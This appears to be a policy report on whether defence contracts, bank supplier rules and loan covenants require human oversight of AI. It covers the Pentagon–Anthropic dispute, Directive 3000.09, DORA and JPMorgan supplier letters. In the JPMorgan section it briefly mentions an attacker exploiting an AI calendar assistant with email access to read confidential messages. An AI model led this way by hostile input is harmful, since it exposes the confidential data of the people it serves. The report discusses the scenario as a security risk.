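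Anthropic's best argument is based on what it knows about Claude from training and testing it. It judged that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for AI, which can assemble far more information about a person than investigators could before. A manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for a job can normally refuse to sell it for that job, even if the sale would be legal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

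The punishment also affects companies outside the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the agreement's $200 million maximum. Another supplier would learn that refusing one military contract could endanger its commercial business too. It might then keep quiet about a safety problem that the Department would want to know about.

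These arguments conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The Department can insist on any lawful use, and Anthropic can refuse and lose the contract to another supplier. Whether the Department also needed an exclusion is harder to settle. It argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude from reaching it through subcontractors. That concern is reasonable, but Lin found no mention of it in Michael's memo and no explanation of why ordinary rules on subcontractors would fail. A direct contract term forbidding Claude in the Department's work would have addressed the concern without labeling the company a security threat.

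In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, in an order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. That concern about wartime interference is a good reason to let the military stop using a product, but a weaker one for discouraging contractors from buying it for civilian work.

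### What the Department's own rule requires

An "any lawful use" term leaves the limits on AI to legislation and the Department's own policies. For weapons, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department first issued it in 2012, and the edition in force when the dispute began dates from January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet this requirement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, without approving each strike. The Department must also test the weapon in realistic conditions and train its operators.

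Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some systems, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles, where a person might be too slow to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

So the directive requires human oversight but allows the kind of weapon that Anthropic's policy ruled out. In February the Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the Department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Human involvement" could mean approving every target or only switching the weapon on, so the statement doesn't show how much the two sides disagreed.

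They also disagreed about who could change the limit. The Secretary can revise a directive without Anthropic's agreement, whereas a contractual ban would last until both sides changed it or the contract ended. The directive does not cover surveillance, for which "lawful use" means whatever the Constitution, statutes and intelligence rules permit.

### What rival companies accepted

Hours after the Department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The excerpts it published allow all lawful purposes but forbid using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety software, limited the models to cloud servers and arranged for staff with security clearances to be involved.

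OpenAI's weapons term is weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids, so it permits any autonomous weapon that Directive 3000.09 permits. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Department to the rules in force at signing, even if they later change. That would be a valuable protection, but outsiders can't confirm it without the full contract. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, which the California court describes. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, and he was too dismissive of the technical controls. A supplier that runs the model on its own terms and has people working alongside the customer may notice misuse that would go undetected under a stricter written ban alone.

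Other companies reportedly accepted broad terms. Press reports in February said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, reports described a Google agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement states that the parties do not intend the system for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. The government can read the clause on surveillance and weapons as a statement of intent, and Google would have little power to enforce a different reading.

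### Where the bargaining power lay

The Department's buying power did not change Anthropic's position, but it did help the Department get broader terms elsewhere, because other companies could supply similar models. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic had tried to act as a gatekeeper over its own customer, but the customer could go elsewhere, which is the weakness in gatekeeping that Kraakman had pointed out.

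Anthropic's restrictions were also hard to enforce while they lasted. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not directly see how the Department used Claude. If an official had broken the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have known. A right to audit could have helped, but a military customer is unlikely to let a supplier inspect classified operations. An independent inspector with a security clearance would be a more realistic check, and would also answer the objection that a private company should not supervise the armed forces.

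The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Department more leverage in future negotiations. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some may do so even where the exclusion doesn't apply, because losing a defence contract would cost them more than replacing a chatbot.

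A future administration could use the same buying power to demand more human oversight. It could replace "any lawful use" with a requirement that a named officer approve every target an AI system proposes, and refuse to buy from companies whose systems don't support this. Suppliers would have a strong commercial reason to comply, but the requirement would last only as long as the Department wanted it.

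## What do banks require of the companies that sell them AI?

Banks mostly require their AI suppliers to hand over documents, accept audits, give notice of changes and help the bank move elsewhere when a contract ends. Human oversight appears less often in the published rules and is found mainly in guidance and proposals.

Banks make these demands because their supervisors hold them responsible for work that outside companies do. In the United States, the main text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). It comes from three regulators: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits; and the Federal Reserve. Under this guidance, using an outside company "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Bankers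 use the term "third-party risk management" for the checks they make on outside companies before and during a contract.

### How one duty reaches the model developer

Suppose a US bank buys software that assesses loan applications and sends each one to an LLM that a different company developed and runs. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give them the specific reasons. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model assessed the application, and the bank's examiners can compare the stated reasons with the files.

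The bank can give accurate reasons only if the software records them. Its contract should require the supplier to log the factors and model version behind each recommendation, and to warn the bank before changing the model. The supplier needs similar promises from the LLM's developer, such as a fixed version and notice before the developer withdraws it. But the developer is probably a much larger company with standard terms that the supplier may be unable to change. Federal contractors made the same complaint about GSA's draft clause.

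If the developer changes the model and the logged reasons no longer match the decisions, the refused applicant complains to the bank and the examiner criticises it. The bank may have a claim against its supplier, but the supplier may have no claim against the developer.

Better logging doesn't fully solve this, because an LLM's explanation of its answer can differ from how it actually produced the answer. A cautious supplier could use the LLM only to extract facts from documents, and leave the recommendation to a simpler scoring model that the bank can test.

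### What US supervisors expect

The 2023 guidance suggests contract terms on performance, audits, subcontractors, notice of major changes at the supplier, and termination, but none on human review of an AI system's decisions. The agencies stressed when they published the guidance that it does not have the force of law. Banks follow it anyway because the laws behind it are binding, and an examiner who finds a violation will want to know how the bank was supervising its supplier.

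The agencies now want to replace their 2023 guidance. Their September 2026 proposal would drop the lists of factors for banks to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do, but examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The agencies have extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish revising it.

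The agencies reasonably argue that long lists encourage box-ticking, but a list also helps a bank's negotiator, who can tell a reluctant supplier that examiners look for an audit clause.

The proposal could also draw attention away from harm to customers. The 2023 guidance calls for closer oversight of outside companies whose work has a significant effect on customers. The proposal instead defines a higher-risk relationship as one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. An AI system that wrongly freezes a few hundred accounts a month may cause neither, and it isn't disrupted in the ordinary sense, because it keeps running.

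Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty model. The agencies revised this guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version. The guidance covers how banks test, validate and monitor models, including those they buy. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

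The banking guidance covers statistical models but not LLMs. A bank that buys a statistical credit score can therefore cite the guidance when it asks the seller for validation papers, but it has to justify the same request some other way if it buys an LLM that reads loan files. GSA's final clause for federal suppliers, by contrast, covers LLMs and leaves out statistical models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the problems of AI agents themselves.

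The exclusion doesn't protect banks from supervisors' criticism. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. In April the agencies promised to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. No such request appears in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2.

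The OCC addressed human oversight in November, in a framework for its examiners. The framework refers to AI in general as "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It includes sections on supplier risk and on "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls (OCC, 2026), which usually mean, respectively, that a person approves an action beforehand and that a person monitors it and can stop it.

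The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Banks will surely read it anyway to see what examiners may ask.

Under the framework, a bank may classify the risk of an AI use partly by the degree of human oversight, and riskier uses may call for stronger controls. A bank could therefore add a reviewer who approves everything, put the system in a lower risk class and face fewer questions about it. Examiners would have to check what the reviewer does before they accept the classification.

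Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI. These are also optional for examiners.

### The EU, the UK and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and is binding, unlike the US guidance. Under Article 28, a bank that uses an outside technology service remains fully responsible for complying with the law. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. Article 29 requires the bank to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

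Article 30 requires every contract to describe the service, state where data is located, set out termination rights, and oblige the supplier to help with incidents and cooperate with supervisors. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also accept performance targets, report developments that could materially affect the service, and grant unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. It must keep providing the service during a transition period if the bank leaves.

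None of the three articles requires people to supervise an AI system. A fraud detector that is online all year could meet every availability target while blocking thousands of legitimate payments. A bank can partly fix this by adding the rate of wrongly blocked payments to the performance targets.

European duties on human review come from other laws. Data protection law generally lets a person ask for human intervention when a bank fully automates a significant decision about them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The supplier of the score then has this duty directly, regardless of its contract with the bank. The AI Act also classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its oversight duties will apply to them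 from December 2027.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects banks' contracts for important outsourced work to include audit, access and exit terms. Its model-risk principles, in effect since May 2024, cover AI models and models bought from other companies, and require a named senior manager to be responsible for the bank's model-risk framework. The principles lack the American exclusion for generative AI, but they apply only to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Neither the outsourcing expectations nor the model-risk principles set a general rule that a person must review AI decisions.

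The Monetary Authority of Singapore came closest to a direct requirement for banks. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that list human oversight among the controls a financial institution should apply. The proposal covers generative AI, AI agents and AI from outside suppliers.

| Text | Status | Audit, notice and exit | Human oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US third-party guidance, 2023** | Guidance | Suggested contract terms | Not mentioned |
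| **US proposed replacement, 2026** | Proposed guidance | Lists of contract factors dropped | No reported provision |
| **US model-risk guidance, 2026** | Guidance, excludes generative AI and agents | Validation and monitoring of bought-in models | Not in the OCC's summary |
| **OCC examiner framework, 2026** | Aid for examiners | Section on supplier risk | Separate section |
| **DORA, Articles 28–30** | Binding law | Required, with stricter terms for critical functions | Not mentioned |
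| **UK outsourcing and model-risk statements** | Supervisory expectations | Expected for important outsourcing | No general rule on reviewing decisions |
| **Singapore AI guidelines, 2025** | Proposal | Controls on outside AI | Included |

### What banks ask for in practice

A 2024 review by the Singapore authority found that some banks there had added clauses to their contracts with AI suppliers. The clauses covered performance guarantees, data protection, audit rights, and notice when a supplier introduces AI into an existing product. Some banks also ran their own tests to make up for what a supplier would not disclose.

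Other accounts are mostly advice from companies that sell compliance or lending software. In *AI Is Already Influencing Your Loan Decisions. Is Your Governance Keeping Up?*, DeLeon tells lenders to ask how the supplier developed and validated the model, what data it trained the model on, and how it tests for bias. To show what a bad model can cost, DeLeon cites a lender's $2.5 million settlement in Massachusetts, which was tied partly to fair-lending violations in AI-driven underwriting.

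DeLeon also wants notice before a material change to the model goes live, and reports that contracts often lack this term. Advance notice may be the most valuable item on the list. If a supplier retrains its model every month and the bank tests it once a year, 11 of the 12 versions reach customers without the bank testing them. With notice, the bank can rerun its tests on a fixed set of old applications and review the cases where the new version gives a different answer.

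Documentation matters because banks often don't fully understand the AI they buy. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34 percent had a complete one. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Outside companies supplied a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. Banks have adopted much more AI since the survey, so these figures are a rough guide to the present.

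Bank Director's *What Every Bank Should Know About AI in Lending*, an article sponsored by a lending-software company, advises boards to find out who is responsible for a system's performance and for fixing problems. It also recommends tracking how often employees override the system by rejecting its recommendation. An override rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that employees approve everything. A bank could find out which by planting errors and checking whether employees catch them.

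The people who review decisions about customers usually work for the bank, so the bank needs a product they can supervise. It needs contract terms about the supplier's staff only if it outsources the whole job, such as handling complaints.

Some buyers rely on short contracts instead of detailed ones. Allegra Driscoll, chief technology officer of the lender Bread Financial, does not sign generative AI contracts longer than a year and sometimes pays two suppliers for similar tools to see which performs better, according to QOSHE's *Amid the ‘SaaSpocalypse,’ CIOs and CTOs take a harder line* (2026). A supplier has good reason to answer a bank's questions when its contract is up for renewal every year and the bank already uses a rival's tool. Small banks may not be able to afford two suppliers.

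### What JPMorgan Chase asked for

The best-known demand from a bank to its suppliers concerns cybersecurity and has little to do with human oversight. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, warned in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that businesses had come to depend on a few companies that deliver software over the internet, so one breach could harm many customers at once. He wrote that the bank had needed to cut off certain compromised suppliers over the previous three years. He called for continuous evidence that security controls work, and urged customers to reject insecure connections between outside services and their own systems.

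The letter mentions AI only as something that makes these risks worse. For example, an attacker could exploit an AI calendar assistant with access to company email to read confidential messages. The letter doesn't call for anyone to review an AI system's decisions.

The letter does not require documentation of training data, fairness assessments or monitoring, and it supplies no templates, so it is not evidence that banks demand AI documentation. Some readers still took it for an AI policy. *Infrastructure for Trust* (Buckley, 2025), an article for the trade association techUK, reported that JPMorgan was now requiring all of these and that the letter supplied templates.

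*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter caused a stir at a large security conference and long afterwards. JPMorgan then updated the standard controls it requires of suppliers. The changes, listed in JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), include an inventory of the components in each piece of software and stricter network monitoring. Suppliers must also tell the bank before making a change that materially affects its services, and subcontractors must meet the same requirements.

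None of the changes mentions AI, but some general controls would apply to it. In its earlier *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022), JPMorganChase told suppliers to apply the controls to new and emerging technologies. The 2025 update requires every account to be traceable to an individual user, so a supplier that gives an AI agent its own account would have to link that account to a person. JPMorganChase probably had shared passwords in mind, but the rule could help an investigator find out who was in charge of an agent.

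JPMorgan did ask for human oversight on February 24, 2026, in a one-page letter that received far less attention. *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (Fox, 2026) told AI suppliers that their systems should include "record keeping, and human oversight", along with labels for AI-generated content and CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. It adds that the bank relies on suppliers' compliance to meet its own legal obligations.

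JPMorgan's letter passes a duty set by legislators on to its suppliers, but it is a weak requirement because it doesn't define human oversight, set a test or mention a penalty. It also makes the same request of every AI supplier, although under the AI Act only high-risk systems carry a CE marking, so the supplier of a meeting-notes tool could not fully comply. JPMorgan's contracts may be much more precise, but they are private.

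### When the supplier is bigger than the bank

Unlike JPMorgan, a community bank often can't expect suppliers to answer its letters, especially its core provider, the company that runs its basic records of accounts, loans and payments. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how the risk of using a supplier becomes a risk of depending on it when the bank has no power to negotiate. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that regulators have found core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks.

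Suppose a core provider serves 1,000 banks of equal size and adds an AI fraud detector to its package. A bank that objects to the terms can threaten to leave, but it would have to move every customer account to a new system, and the provider would lose only 0.1 percent of its revenue, so the provider can safely ignore the threat. The bank has even less leverage over a large AI developer, because it would account for an even smaller share of the developer's revenue.

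Large AI and cloud companies also have few rivals. In the 2024 UK survey, the three most commonly named companies accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44 percent of the model providers. Even a big bank has limited alternatives, which may be partly why JPMorgan published its complaints, which it could have raised privately, and asked other customers to join in.

When the US agencies were preparing the 2023 guidance, some commenters asked them to acknowledge that banks may have limited negotiating power. Others wanted a "safe harbor" for small banks that can't vet suppliers thoroughly. In the final text, the agencies advise a bank with little leverage to understand what it has failed to obtain, decide whether it can accept the remaining risk and, if not, look for another supplier or do the work itself. This advice is sensible but doesn't help much if every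 core provider offers the same terms.

Accepting standard terms weakens some protections more than others. Without the supplier's agreement, the bank can't inspect the supplier's records or learn about changes in advance. But the bank's own staff can still supervise the product if it allows overrides. The bank can use the fraud detector only for recommendations, have an employee confirm each account freeze, and plant false alarms to test that employee. Human oversight may therefore be easier for a small bank to arrange than a proper audit, although the bank has to pay the staff.

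Banks and regulators have tried several ways to increase small banks' power, including sharing the work of checking suppliers. Five large US financial companies, including JPMorgan, founded TruSight to assess each supplier once and share the result. S&P Global bought it in 2023. If 100 banks each spend 80 hours checking the same supplier, the total is 8,000 hours, while one shared review could take 400 hours and be much more thorough. But if the shared reviewer misses a fault, all 100 banks miss it, and a general assessment can't show whether a particular bank's staff use the system properly.

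Banks could also share what they know about prices and terms. In late 2025, the OCC asked community banks about their problems with large suppliers. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes the questions covered barriers to adopting AI and ways for the OCC to help banks share information on suppliers' performance and contract terms. A bank would find it much easier to ask for notice of model changes if it knew a competitor had obtained it.

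Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the FDIC is in early discussions with trade groups about a body that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks. The proposed third-party guidance would let banks use such a body's work. Whether certification helps with human oversight depends on what the standard tests. Who pays also matters, because a certifier that depends on suppliers' fees is in much the same position as the auditor that Facebook hired to certify its privacy practices.

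The most forceful remedy is for the government to supervise large suppliers directly. Since 1962, US banking agencies have had some power to examine companies that serve banks, and in September 2026 they issued a statement on supervising core providers to community banks. Such supervision could reveal how a core provider tests its AI, which no small bank could find out on its own. The developer of the underlying model is further removed, because it supplies the core provider rather than the bank.

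The UK Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector and place them under supervision. The regime began in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. Separately, a British bank is expected to tell its supervisor when an important supplier refuses terms the bank needs to comply with the rules. If several banks report the same supplier, the supervisor can see a shared problem that each bank might have blamed on its own weakness in negotiation.

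The EU has gone furthest. In November 2025 its financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The list did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can use AI models through the cloud companies that were on it. Supervisors can inspect a listed company and, if it refuses to cooperate, fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. If the company ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service. These inspections cover the security and continuity of the technology. The bank and its own supervisor remain responsible for whether a loan officer reads the file before accepting the software's decision to refuse a loan.

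## Do lenders make human oversight a condition of credit?

A lender can use a loan agreement in several ways to require human oversight of a borrower's AI. Lawyers have begun to recommend terms that come close to requiring it, but there is very little public evidence that lenders have signed such terms.

### How a loan could require oversight

Suppose a company that uses AI to process claims for health insurers wants to borrow $40 million for five years. Its software proposes which claims to refuse, and its employees check the proposals. If they check badly, patients may sue, the insurers may cancel their contracts, and the company may be unable to repay. The lender could address that risk at each stage of the loan:

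| Part of the loan | What it could require | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks before lending** | Evidence of who reviews refusals and how often they reverse them | The lender declines or charges more |
| **Conditions for paying out** | A passed test of the reviewers | The company gets no money yet |
| **Statements of fact** | A declaration that a trained employee reviews every refusal | A false statement can be an event of default |
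| **Covenants** | Continued reviews and a minimum test score | The company usually has time to repair the breach |
| **Regular reports** | Quarterly test results and notice of serious failures | A missing report is also a breach |
| **Price changes** | An interest rate that depends on the test score | The company pays more interest |
| **Events of default** | Repair of any breach by a deadline | The lender can stop lending or demand repayment |

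A covenant is a borrower's promise to do or not do something while the loan lasts. An event of default is a breach that lets the lender demand early repayment or use other remedies.

The lender has the most power before it pays out, and it loses most of that power if it pays the whole $40 million at once. With a credit line, the company normally has to repeat its statements of fact each time it borrows, so a company that had stopped reviewing refusals would have to admit it or make a false statement.

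Loans tied to environmental or social targets are a precedent for price changes. AMD, the chip maker, signed a credit agreement in 2022 that refers to a "Sustainability Adjustment" and names a bank as its sustainability structuring agent. The interest rate on such loans usually moves by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $40 million loan, a change of 0.05 percentage points is $20,000 a year, less than the cost of employing one reviewer.

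Most loan agreements already contain a covenant to obey the law, which may matter more than any of these. Once the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply in December 2027, a borrower that breaches them could also breach its loan agreement. But this covenant often excuses violations that are unlikely to do the borrower serious financial damage, and it adds nothing where the law doesn't require oversight.

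### One covenant, from breach to waiver

Suppose the claims company promises that its reviewers will catch at least 90 percent of the 200 wrong refusals planted among their files each quarter. On July 20, it reports that they caught 150, or 75 percent.

The lender can't yet demand its money back, because the agreement gives the company 30 days to repair the breach. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, recommends repair periods of 15 to 30 days for a related kind of loan, the kind that private credit funds themselves take out. A month is enough time to send a late report but not to hire and train reviewers, so the company slows the software down, gives its staff a refresher course and repeats the test on August 17. The staff catch 168 errors, or 84 percent. Two days later the repair period ends and the breach becomes an event of default.

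The lender could now demand its $40 million back, but the company has already spent the money, so the demand would probably bankrupt it. If a forced sale raised $24 million, the lender would lose $16 million. If the lender waits and the company fails later, with less left to sell, the lender might recover only $16 million and lose $24 million. Leaving interest aside, demanding repayment now makes sense only if the chance of a later failure is above two-thirds (16 ÷ 24). A score of 84 percent is far from enough evidence that the chance is that high.

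A financially healthy borrower could repay the loan by borrowing elsewhere. The lender would recover its money but lose a good customer, and the oversight covenant would end with the loan.

So the lender will most likely grant a waiver for a fee, perhaps 0.25 percent ($100,000). It might also ask for an outside tester and monthly results until the reviewers pass twice in a row. Law Insider's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver*, a real example unrelated to AI, shows how narrowly lenders draft these documents. The waiver is "one-time" and covers only the defaults it specifies, and the borrower releases the lenders from legal claims in return.

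This does not help patients whose claims the company wrongly refused between April and August. The lender could make the company reopen those files as a condition of the waiver, but it has little financial reason to do so unless it expects lawsuits. It also has a reason not to manage the repair too closely, since courts sometimes hold a lender liable when it takes control of a borrower's business.

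Lenders treat financial covenants in much the same way. The law firm Sidley explains in *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) that these covenants exist mainly to give early warning and start a conversation while the borrower can still fix the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that covenant defaults, meaning breaches other than missed payments, had risen from 2.2 percent in 2024 to 3.5 percent, based on data from the advisory firm Lincoln International. When software companies began missing their targets, lenders worked to change the targets and put off a planned switch from revenue-based to earnings-based tests, according to Tracy.

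A breach can still change how a company behaves. The economists Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi examined filings by US public companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10 and 20 percent reported breaching a financial covenant each year. Afterwards, these companies cut their investment and debt, and more replaced their chief executive. An oversight covenant could have a similar effect, but lenders know much less about fixing a review process than a company's finances.

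### Has anyone signed such a loan?

The law firm Goulston & Storrs makes the clearest proposal, in *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026). It suggests that lenders find out how AI drives a borrower's revenue and how far the business depends on outside data and tools. The borrower could then state that it has the right to use its training data and knows of no misuse of its models. It could also report material model failures, regulators' inquiries and lawsuits over AI. For borrowers that depend heavily on AI, the firm suggests a covenant to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks, internal controls, and risk management policies".

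That covenant wouldn't require a person to review or stop anything. The claims company could comply by having a well-written policy and a committee that meets twice a year, even if its reviewers approved every refusal. The reporting duty looks more useful, because a lender that hears about a model failure can ask who was supposed to catch it.

Other legal advice mostly concerns different risks. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) suggests covenants on the borrower's intellectual property, because lawsuits over training data could weaken an AI company's ability to repay. LexisNexis' practice note *Commercial lending to AI companies and AI-using businesses* covers drafting such loans, for lawyers in England.

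LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025), which announces a tracker of publicly filed agreements, reports that borrowers and lenders have started to include AI provisions, among them "general AI covenants". This is the best sign that lenders have gone beyond advice. The phrase could cover a duty to supervise AI, but it could equally cover data rights or compliance with AI laws.

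Web searches turn up no signed loan agreement that requires human oversight of AI. Such a clause could easily exist in an unpublished loan, or go unnoticed in a published one that runs to hundreds of pages. But if these clauses were common, lawyers would probably be naming the borrowers by now, as they do with loans backed by cryptocurrency. LSTA's *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026), a quarterly review from the US loan market's trade association, lists six companies with publicly filed crypto-backed loan agreements and describes the terms they are converging on. The review discusses AI as a force separating strong software borrowers from weak ones, but oversight of AI isn't among its main themes.

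No template has turned up either. The Loan Market Association (LMA), which publishes standard loan documents in Europe, has written about AI mainly as a tool for lenders themselves. The LMA's *AI in the Loan Markets* notes that software can monitor only some covenants, because many contain qualitative terms that a person has to interpret. Under an oversight covenant, a lender could track a planted-error score on a spreadsheet, but would need a specialist to decide whether a governance framework is "reasonable".

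Competition among lenders also makes new covenants hard to introduce. In Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms*, Ben Davis of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland expected some private lenders to accept looser covenants, or none, to win business in 2026. LSTA found that the market still broadly favoured borrowers in the second quarter, though terms tightened slightly. A financially strong claims company could therefore pick a lender that didn't ask about its reviewers, while a weak one would have less choice but might struggle to pay for more reviewers.

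Goulston & Storrs doesn't expect a uniform standard for AI terms soon. That seems right, and a standard for human oversight seems even further off.

### What the Federal Reserve asked

The Federal Reserve asked banks two questions about AI in *The January 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026). One was whether they had become more or less likely since January 2025 to approve business loans in sectors with different exposure to AI. The other was how AI affected borrowers in six groups of industries. The Federal Reserve sent out the survey on December 10, 2025, and published the results on February 2, 2026. Sixty US banks and 18 US branches and agencies of foreign banks responded.

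The US banks' answers appear in the Federal Reserve's *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*:

- For sectors that AI harms, 31 of 53 banks (58 percent) had become less likely to approve a loan, and one had become more likely.
- For sectors that benefit from AI, 12 of 54 banks had become more likely to approve a loan, and three less likely.
- For sectors with little exposure to AI, all 54 banks reported no change.

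Banks with at least $100 billion in assets were the most cautious about sectors that AI harms, and 13 of 19 were less likely to lend to them. In response to the second question, more banks said AI was beneficial than harmful in every group. Opinion was most divided on business and professional services, where 32 of 55 banks thought AI helped their borrowers and 11 thought it hurt them.

These questions measure exposure to AI, not oversight of it. If the claims company dismissed all its reviewers and doubled its profits, a loan officer could reasonably count it as benefiting from AI. The questions also cover whole sectors, so they can't show whether a bank treats a careful company differently from a careless one.

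*Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, reports that by the end of 2025 private credit funds had lent over $500 billion, or 19 percent of their direct loans, to companies that sell software by subscription. If AI lets customers replace that software, the funds lose money however well the borrowers supervise their own systems.

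In the regular part of the survey, the Federal Reserve asks banks whether they have changed their loan covenants. US banks reported essentially no change overall for the last quarter of 2025, but a few AI covenants wouldn't show up in such a broad answer. The Federal Reserve could learn much more by adding one question on whether banks ask borrowers who supervises their AI.

### Development banks already lend with conditions

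Development banks finance projects and companies, mostly in poorer countries, and have attached social and environmental conditions to their money for decades. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, is the largest that lends to private companies. IFC's *ESG Policies and Standards* refers to eight Performance Standards that set out clients' duties on matters such as working conditions, pollution, land acquisition and biodiversity. The current edition dates from 2012, and none of the eight standards is about AI.

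The first standard requires clients to identify and manage the social risks of a project, and normally to give affected communities a way to complain. IFC could interpret this to cover, for example, an algorithm that decides which farmers get credit. In 2020, IFC staff also proposed a voluntary code of conduct for AI and similar technologies, but such a code doesn't bind a borrower unless the loan agreement includes it.

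IFC is revising its standards for the first time since 2012, as Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* explains. IFC expects to finish a first round of discussions in December 2026 and open a public consultation in January 2027. AI may not get much attention. In April, IFC (2026) presented a summary of civil society groups' requests, with headings such as climate, biodiversity, mining, disability and Indigenous peoples, but none for AI. The groups did ask for covenants on climate disclosure in financial agreements, and a similar request for AI oversight would fit the same process.

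DEG, a German development finance institution, goes further. Its guide for investors in technology companies, *Responsible Investment in Technology*, rates companies as high risk if they automate decisions in areas such as recruitment, finance or health care with little insight into the algorithm and no oversight or testing across contexts. It rates them as low risk if their algorithms are transparent, predictable and under human oversight. The investor then agrees an action plan with the company, backs it with a contract clause and monitors progress.

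Among these institutions, DEG's guide comes closest to a lender's oversight condition, but DEG wrote it mainly for funds that invest in start-ups, and investors may choose whether to use it. Its scoring also has a flaw, because the overall rating averages four kinds of risk and can hide a high score in one of them. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, a recruitment company that scores high for its unsupervised algorithm and low on the other three risks averages 1.5, halfway between low and medium. The guide partly corrects for this by recommending an outside specialist when any single risk scores high.

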